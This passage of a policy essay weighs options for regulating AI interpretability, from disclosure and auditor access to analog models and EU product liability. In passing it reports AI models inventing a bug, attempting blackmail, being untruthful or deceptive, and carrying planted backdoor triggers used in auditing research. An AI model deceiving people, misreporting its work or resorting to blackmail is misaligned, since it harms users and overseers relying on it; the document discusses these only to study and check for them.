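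OpenAI published its own suggestions within hours. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), companies would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate each time a model was about to cross a set level of ability. OpenAI would base the levels mainly on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^(average of −ln p)

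Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. If p is always 1/4, the perplexity is 4, as though the model were guessing among four equally likely tokens. If p is always 1/2, the perplexity is 2. A lower perplexity means better prediction. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that the figures are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from its internal code.

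At the first level, the proof would focus on how well people can monitor the model. OpenAI chose this focus because it has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. A developer could presumably pass with a model that reasons in plain English, even if nobody knew which of its parts produced the words. But the requirement would make some insight into a model's reasoning a condition of building a more capable one, which neither company had proposed in June. OpenAI leaves open who would enforce it.

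## Requirements that stop short of a full explanation

Dario Amodei wants people to understand AI models sooner than most of his rivals seem to. In April 2025 he called it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to know nothing about how very powerful AI works. He bet that interpretability would reliably diagnose problems even in very advanced models within five to ten years, but feared that such models might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. Even so, he thought it made no sense to require companies to examine their models' internals, "at least at this stage", because nobody could say what the law should require. He preferred lighter measures, such as disclosure rules, more researchers, and export controls that might give the United States an extra year or two.

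On his own forecast, a mandate passed now would come into force at least three years before the method it depends on.

### Whether a law would freeze the science or speed it up

A law that requires explanations has to describe what counts as one, and lawmakers can only describe the methods they know. A legislature writing such a law in 2024 might well have named sparse autoencoders. Google DeepMind cut back its work on them in March 2025, but companies would have had to keep training them until the legislature changed the law.

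This has happened to other products. American car rules required sealed-beam headlamps in a few standard sizes until 1983. By then, European makers had been fitting replaceable halogen bulbs for about two decades.

Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), who work at the AI company Lexsi Labs, take the opposite view in *Interpretability as Alignment*. They think mandates, outside audits and public benchmarks could give developers a financial reason to make their models understandable. There is some evidence that this works, since existing laws already create some demand for interpretability without naming a method. Amodei mentions that lenders can't use some AI for mortgages because the law requires them to explain their decisions, and that Anthropic hopes to sell interpretability to industries that need explanations.

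Lawmakers have also forced engineers to invent things. In 1970 Congress told carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel in exhaust by 90% within about five years, although nobody knew how. The carmakers won several delays, but most American cars of the 1975 model year had catalytic converters, and new cars met the full limits in the early 1980s. California was less successful in 1990, when it required 2% of the cars that large makers sold there in 1998 to produce no exhaust. It dropped that target in 1996 because batteries weren't good enough.

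In both cases an inspector could measure success at the exhaust pipe, so the law didn't have to name a technology. Nobody has an equivalent measurement for explanations. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, a Stanford study, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues examined whether companies could comply with proposed AI rules. They found three technical problems with requiring every AI system to explain its outputs: existing methods struggle with the most advanced models, experts disagree about which method is right, and the requirement may make models less accurate. They knew of no proposal for companies to analyse a model's individual parameters, but expected that such a proposal would have similar problems.

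The freezing argument is therefore an objection to a law that names a method, and the lack of a measure is an objection to one that doesn't. Neither objection rules out requiring things that companies can supply today. Several people have proposed such requirements, which can be judged by the same four tests as a full mandate: whether a legislature can draft it, whether outsiders can check compliance, whether it helps predict behaviour, and what it costs.

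### Publishing what the company looked at

Amodei suggested that companies should disclose how they use interpretability to test models before release. He hoped that they would learn from each other and compete to look responsible. Such a requirement would be easy to draft and follow. Anthropic already discloses some of this in its system cards, and a company that doesn't use interpretability could comply by saying so.

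Whether disclosure would change anything depends on who reads it. Guha and colleagues report that disclosure works best when people can understand the information, act on it and verify it. American companies' financial statements do fairly well on all three, because analysts interpret them and shareholders can sell or sue. After new disclosure rules, hedge funds changed their internal governance, which made their reports more accurate. By contrast, California's Proposition 65 warnings about carcinogens are so common that shoppers often ignore them.

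A report on a model's internals would also need expert readers, and large customers could act on it by buying a different model. The main weakness of such a report is that it would be hard to verify. If a developer writes that it searched millions of features and found no sign of deception, nobody outside the company can repeat the search.

Even a simple disclosure requirement can fail. In 2020 a presidential order required American federal agencies to list their uses of AI. At best half of the agencies known to use AI published a list, and Customs and Border Protection refused to count its face-scanning system as AI. "Interpretability" is a vaguer term than "AI", and a company could claim to have used interpretability methods after looking at a few heat maps.

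### Giving evaluators the weights

White-box access, which includes access to a model's weights, would let outsiders check such claims. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that an auditor who can only send prompts and read answers will miss too much. An auditor with the weights can calculate which changes to a prompt would make a harmful answer more likely, instead of guessing. The auditor can also retrain the model briefly to look for dangerous abilities that don't show up in normal use, or examine its internal activity while it answers.

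*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends the simpler kind of access, prompting the model, as the minimum for any audit. Prompting works on every type of model, its results show what the model does, and it avoids some of the risks of deeper access. The paper does not settle when an auditor needs more access, so the two positions are compatible.

The main risk is theft, since anyone who copies the weights has the model, but an auditor doesn't need a copy. *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security* (Bau, McGrath and colleagues, 2025) describes the National Deep Inference Fabric, a research system that keeps the weights on a secure computer. Researchers send code to that computer, which runs it on the model's internal calculations and returns the results. The model's owner can monitor what they do and limit how much they download.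 Bau directs the system and the paper asks for funding for it, so he isn't a neutral judge, but the system is still a counterexample to the claim that inspection requires handing over the weights.

There is reasonably good evidence that access to a model's weights and training data helps, though most of it doesn't depend on circuits. In Anthropic's planted-fault exercise, only the teams with the weights and training data succeeded. The best tool for untruthful models in *Pando* also needed the weights, but it wasn't circuit tracing.

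To be useful, a law granting a right to "access" would have to specify the time, computing power, tools and right to publish. Otherwise, a company could comply by offering a chat window and a short deadline. Suppose a team of four gets the weights for three days, as long as Apollo Research had with GPT-6 Astra. Working eight hours a day, they would have 96 person-hours. At one to two hours per attribution graph, they could trace between 48 and 96 prompts, and at the success rate that Anthropic reported in 2025, between 12 and 24 of the graphs would make sense. The employee-like access that Amodei proposed in November 2026 would solve most of these problems if a law defined it.

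### Looking inside after an accident

Regulators could also require developers to examine a model's internals only after something has gone wrong. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines come close to this, since they call for experiments to find how training produced serious misbehaviour. California's SB 53 already requires developers to report critical incidents, so a legislature could add a duty to investigate them and keep the evidence.

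This avoids the problem of endless possible inputs, because the investigators know which input caused the harm. They can run the same model on the same text and record everything that happens inside it. Researchers used much the same method to examine the coding session in which Claude Opus 4.6 invented a bug.

It works only if the company has kept the exact version of the model, the full text of the conversation and the settings. Storing a terabyte of weights costs only tens of dollars a month, but a developer that replaces its model every few weeks has to remember to save each version. Sengupta and colleagues propose building models with "audit hooks", permanent logs that link each decision to the parts of the model that produced it. Companies can already keep the ordinary records, which would be enough to start with.

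A law that requires an investigation can't guarantee an answer. Investigators might not find one for an incident like the Hugging Face attack, in which hundreds of agents took part. The duty to investigate also begins only after the harm, although what investigators learn may prevent the next case.

### Choosing a model that people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should use a black box if an interpretable model performs just as well. By "interpretable" she means a model simple enough, or restricted enough in form, for people to follow its actual calculation. A weaker version of the proposal would only require companies to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

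Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information. Rudin reports that three if-then rules based on age and past crimes are equally accurate. The extra complexity also introduces mistakes. If clerks enter each item wrongly 1% of the time, the chance that a form with 130 items contains at least one error is

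1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.73

Explaining COMPAS from the outside has caused confusion too. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores. Their model used race, and they concluded that COMPAS did as well. Rudin thinks COMPAS may use only things like age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. People could check whether the three rules use race by reading them.

The dispute is about accuracy. Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, at least for data in neat columns with meaningful labels. When she worked on predicting faults in New York's power grid, different algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on the same data. Readable models helped her team find errors in the data, and correcting those errors improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which she co-wrote, questions whether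 anyone ever needs a black box for a high-stakes decision and says that most people never try to build an alternative.

The pneumonia models that Rich Caruana's team worked on support both sides. In the 1990s the neural network scored 0.86, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing, and the simple model the researchers considered safer scored 0.77. So a rule like Rudin's would have allowed the network despite its mistake about asthma. By 2015, after years of work, the team had closed the gap with a readable model that scored about 0.86.

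The rule would probably constrain the lender's use of its small scorer, which has 20 labelled inputs. In 2018 Rudin's group entered a contest organised by the credit-scoring company FICO and built a readable model that it reported was about as accurate as the black boxes. A regulator would have to decide how large a gap in accuracy to accept. If the lender handles 20,000 applications a year, one percentage point of accuracy is 200 applications. The regulator would also have to stop the lender from testing one weak alternative and giving up, perhaps by letting outsiders compete to build a better one using anonymised records.

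The rule does not restrict chatbots, because no readable model can do what they do. A lender could also escape it by switching to a language model that reads covering letters and claiming that the letters slightly improve its predictions.

### Releasing a small copy for study

*Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a requirement designed for chatbots. Within one to three months of launching a frontier model, a developer would have to publish a smaller one with 0.5% to 5% as many weights. The developer would train it on the same data and then teach it to imitate the large model. Anyone could download it, look for faults and work out repairs, which the developer could then apply to the original.

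This requirement would cost little, an estimated $92,759 for a model with 8 billion weights, or roughly 0.1% of what a frontier model costs to train. It is also easy to draft. A regulator can check that the small model exists, although confirming that it had the same training is harder.

The proposal depends on whether findings from the small model carry over to the large one. In the best evidence cited, researchers gave a model with 0.5 billion weights a hidden trigger that made it misbehave, and found a change to its internal activity that stopped this. They then translated the change for two larger models with the same trigger and cut the rate of misbehaviour from nearly 100% to below 5%. In another study, researchers moved similar changes from models with 1 and 3 billion weights to one with 8 billion.

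Those jumps in size are about three- to eightfold, but under the proposal the large model would be 20 to 200 times bigger than its copy. The copy may lack some of the large model's abilities. The small version of Chinchilla, for example, could barely do the multiple-choice task that DeepMind studied in the large one, so examining it wouldn't have revealed much about how the large one succeeds. Upadhyay and colleagues, who work at the AI company Martian, concede that the research is young and that behaviour which emerges only in large models may not show up in the copy. This means a small model that never attempts blackmail would be poor evidence about a large one.

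The copy would often arrive after the developer had replaced the original, but at this price it could be worth having just for developing methods.

### Buying and funding

Governments can encourage interpretability without requiring it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* recommends that federal agencies prefer interpretable systems, especially for high-stakes uses, by counting a lack of understanding as part of a system's cost. For example, if an opaque system costs $10 million and a more interpretable one costs $10.8 million, a 10% penalty would raise the opaque system's assessed cost to $11 million, and the agency would choose the more interpretable one.

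An agency can start doing this without a new law on AI, and companies that don't want to comply can sell to someone else. But the agency has to judge which system is more interpretable, which the memo describes as "currently challenging". It can easily tell a page of rules from a neural network, but it has no good way to compare two language models, so it might choose the seller with the most attractive diagrams.

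The memo also recommends that the government pay for research. So do Bau and colleagues, who propose that the standards agency NIST set up a working group on access to models' internals. One option in the memo is an *advance market commitment*, a promise to buy a product that doesn't exist yet if someone makes one that meets a specification. In 2009 donors promised $1.5 billion in this way for vaccines against pneumococcal disease in poor countries. They could specify which strains the vaccine had to cover, but a government that promised to buy "an interpretable chatbot" would again need a test of whether a chatbot was interpretable.

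### A mandate that waits for a benchmark

If such a test existed, a legislature could enact a mandate that takes effect only once some method passes the test. The Federation of American Scientists' memo suggests that NIST develop standard measures of interpretability as a first step, though it calls even that "potentially premature".

The law might, for instance, start the duty two years after an independent trial in which a method finds 90% of the faults that researchers have planted in large models and wrongly flags no more than 5% of sound ones. It could also require different analysts to agree, using something like Mahale's filability criterion. No method is close to meeting this standard. The best tool in *AuditBench* found the planted behaviour in 58% of attempts, and it didn't examine the model's internals.

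This approach would answer the argument that a requirement is premature, since companies would have no obligation until the science was ready, and the law wouldn't specify a method. But the benchmark would have to predict success on natural faults, which may be harder to find than planted ones. The approach would also give developers a reason to keep any method from passing the benchmark, and they employ many of the people who could build one.

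The history of the airbag suggests that this is a serious worry. In 1984 the American government ordered carmakers to fit airbags or automatic seat belts, but promised to cancel the order if states with two thirds of the population made drivers wear ordinary belts. Carmakers then spent heavily on lobbying states for seat-belt laws to get the order cancelled. They didn't meet the condition, though the laws they won saved lives. To limit such efforts, a government would have to fund the research and run the trial itself.

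### Making the maker pay for harm

Another approach is to let developers sell systems they don't understand, but make them pay when those systems hurt someone. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024), the EU is about to extend this approach with a new directive that treats software, including AI, as a product. The directive covers products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026.

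An injured person doesn't have to show that the maker was careless, but normally has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. Proving this can be impossible with a neural network. The text that the Council of the European Union (2024) published before the directive was signed therefore eases the burden of proof in several ways.

Suppose the program that checks X-rays for collapsed lungs misses one, and the patient suffers lasting damage. If she sues and her claim is plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, such as error rates for each type of scanner, in a form she can understand. The court must presume the program was defective if the maker refuses, if the program broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned.

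If a claimant still faces "excessive difficulties" because of the technical complexity, she only has to show that a defect is likely, or that it is a likely cause of her injury, and the court must then presume what she has shown to be likely. The directive's introduction gives the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain "the inner workings of an AI system". She doesn't have to explain which features of the system make her case so hard to prove.

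The maker can try to rebut these presumptions, and a good explanation of the network might help, so opacity puts the company that chose it at a disadvantage. The directive doesn't require anyone to produce a mechanistic explanation, though. The maker has to hand over evidence it has, and may have to compile it into new documents, but it doesn't have to carry out new research.

One defence could undo some of this. A maker escapes liability if it proves that the state of scientific knowledge, while it controlled the product, did not allow anyone to discover the defect. A developer might argue that nobody could have found a fault among billions of weights. But the standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, not what that company knew. If researchers publish a method that would have revealed the fault, the defence gets weaker without any change in the law. This is rather like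 a mandate that takes effect only once methods meet a benchmark, except that a court decides case by case whether the method was good enough. Countries can also restrict the defence for particular products.

None of this helps the refused loan applicant, because the directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and loss of personal data, but not purely financial loss. A separate AI Liability Directive might have helped with some other claims, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*).

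The new rules will also take effect at different times in different countries, because each country has to write them into its own law, and an injured person generally can't sue a private company under a directive alone. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* found that only Hungary had written the rules into law by June 2026, while ten countries had published drafts. Ireland still hadn't published a draft five days before the deadline, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Britain's Law Commission has proposed treating software and AI as products too. The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) gives late 2027 as the expected date of the commission's final report.

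Liability is a weak protection against the worst outcomes. A company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns, and compensation comes too late for people who have died. For ordinary injuries, liability has an advantage over most of the other options because the regulator doesn't have to know in advance what kind of explanation, test or design would have prevented the harm.

### The options side by side

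| Requirement | Drafting | Checking | Help in predicting behaviour | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose use of interpretability | Easy, though the term is vague | Hard without access to the model | Little | Very low |
| White-box access for evaluators | Must fix time, tools and right to publish | Evaluators can complain if access is too limited | Moderate; finds some faults that prompting misses | Secure facilities and skilled staff |
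| Investigate internals after an incident | Fairly easy | Others can rerun the saved model | Only for similar future cases | Low for storage, uncertain for research |
| Use a readable model if it performs as well | Must define "readable" and "as well" | Rivals can try to build a better one | High where such a model exists; irrelevant to chatbots | Development time, perhaps some accuracy |
| Release a small analog model | Easy | Easy to see that it exists, harder to confirm its training | Unproven at the proposed sizes | About $93,000 for 8 billion weights, plus staff |
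| Prefer interpretable systems in procurement | Easy, but needs a ranking | Hard for language models | Depends on the ranking | Higher prices for the government |
| Mandate triggered by a benchmark | Needs a benchmark that nobody has yet | Independent trials | Potentially high, but not yet available | Nothing at first, then unknown |
| Liability for harm | Already law in the EU, with national laws still to come | Courts, case by case | Indirect; rewards makers who find faults early | Compensation, insurance and legal fees |
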